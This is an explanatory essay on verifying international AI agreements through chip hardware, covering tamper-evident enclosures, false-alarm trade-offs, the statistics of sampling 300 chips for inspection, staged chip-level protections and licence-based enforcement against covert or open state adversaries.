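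Enclosure size also affects false alarms. Suppose each enclosure wrongly destroys its contents once in 1,000 years on average, and a cluster has 100,000 accelerators. With one accelerator per enclosure, the cluster has 100 false alarms a year, each destroying one accelerator. With 72 per enclosure, it has only 1.4 a year, but each destroys a whole rack. The average loss is 100 accelerators a year in both cases. However, a bigger enclosure would probably need more sensors and have more false alarms per enclosure, and an operator might find it harder to cope with losing a whole rack at once.

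Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners might accept extra costs of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if their leaders strongly support the scheme. A sealed design that needs many spare accelerators could by itself use up the 1% to 2% budget or the 5% one.

### Prototypes in 2026

TamperSec, a startup, is developing AI hardware enclosures with sensor layers, networks of conductive traces and shielding. In an undated job advertisement, it says that the product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. It was also seeking engineers to build prototypes and test them under heat and electrical interference, which suggests that the design was far from finished. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* still listed this kind of enclosure as a proposal.

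FlexHEG seems to have moved more slowly than its supporters hoped. In a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an undated article, puts flexHEG's funding at about $4 million and says developers showed a prototype in November 2024. It adds that the technology wasn't ready to deploy and that no flexHEG projects were active at the time of writing.

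Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that data centres could have the result within one to three years. Even 10 person-years is a small effort for the chip industry. They give no such estimate for an enclosure that could stop a state attacking openly, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether one is possible.

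RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about whole buildings. It says facilities built to protect AI models from advanced states are possible today with proven technologies. But the owner of such a building wants the protection to work. Nobody seems to have published an independent attack on an enclosure around a working accelerator.

### What a sample of 300 chips can show

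Inspectors don't need to examine every accelerator. If a share *p* of the chips has been altered, and the inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability *r*, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips reveals at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *pr*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the chips in a cluster are altered and inspectors always recognise an altered chip, checking a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of finding at least one. This chance hardly depends on the size of the cluster, as long as it is much larger than the sample, but it depends heavily on the share of chips altered, the recognition rate and the sample size.

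| Chips altered | Altered chips that inspectors recognise | Chance that 300 chips reveal one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | About 300 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | About 600 |
| 1% | One in ten | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | All | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling therefore works well against an owner who needs to alter many chips, such as a company hiding a large training run, but badly against a thief who needs only one chip to read a key or a model's weights.

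Inspection is useless if inspectors can't recognise the alteration. Photographing a chip's layers can reveal a changed wire, but destroys the chip. Destroying 300 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, which is only 0.3% of the price of a 100,000-chip cluster. Regular inspections could instead use a method developed by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, which examines silicon with infrared light while the chip stays in its device. But an ordinary infrared lens would probably miss one cut wire because its resolution is too coarse. An enclosure makes the inspector's job easier, because a hole in its wall is much larger than a hole in a chip.

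Inspectors can also flag chips that nobody has altered. If they wrongly flag 1% of untouched chips, a sample of 300 in which 1% are altered will produce about three correct findings and three false ones. Inspectors would need a slower, more reliable test to check each flagged chip before accusing anyone.

The calculation also assumes that every chip is equally likely to be selected. An owner who has altered 1% of the chips will want to report those as lost or broken. The inspectors therefore need a register of all the chips, which CNAS says its proposals also require. They should choose serial numbers themselves at short notice and count any missing chip as a possible violation. Otherwise the owner can alter a few hundred chips and pass every inspection.

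### How much the chip itself should carry

CNAS proposes moving protection into the chip in stages. Exported chips would start with licence firmware. The next generation would be tamper-evident, which CNAS thinks could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later chips would move towards "tamper-proofing", to make inspections less necessary. CNAS would tie export rules to these stages, so that chips with stronger features could go to riskier countries.

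This fits a covert adversary well, since the early stages rely on fear of discovery. An open adversary can ignore those stages, so chips sold to a country that might expel inspectors need the last stage from the start. Nobody can yet promise tamper-proofing, so the exporter would have to decide whether delaying an attacker is good enough.

Petrie and Aarne rely more on the enclosure around their guarantee processor. They consider evidence of tampering enough against a covert adversary, but think an open one calls for permanent disablement. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) aimed for resistance to tampering even by states. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne conceded that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. They still recommend a chip-level boundary inside a larger one, because the outer enclosure makes it harder to reach the inner one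 with an ion beam.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power who has urged caution about hardware-enabled mechanisms, co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which spreads verification over six layers. One layer consists of security features in the chips, and the others use separate monitoring devices or rely on people, including whistleblowers. A covert adversary then has to deceive several largely independent systems, and the scheme doesn't fail if one chip design is broken. But these layers mostly detect violations. If a government breaks an agreement openly, there is little left to detect, and other countries have to decide how to respond.

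The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers auditing the hardware the biggest problem with relying on chips, because a country has little reason to trust a report from a chip it can't check. An enclosure doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse by hiding the chip from the people who need to inspect it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes monitoring a cluster's cables, which avoids the need for a trusted chip. The paper estimates that storing a year of data from 100,000 accelerators would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. But the method assumes that all communication leaves through the monitored connection, and the paper does not resolve how to verify this, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and transmitters. An adversary that did not mind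 being detected could also disconnect the monitor.

Licences can connect inspection to enforcement. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving an owner new licences only after auditors have seen evidence of compliance. If a state then expelled the inspectors, its accelerators would stop running when their current licences ran out, provided that the licence check still worked. But the state could prepare by secretly developing an attack on a few chips it had reported lost, and after the expulsion use it openly on the rest. A specification should therefore not assume that a covert adversary will stay covert, and even a few missing accelerators deserve a serious investigation.
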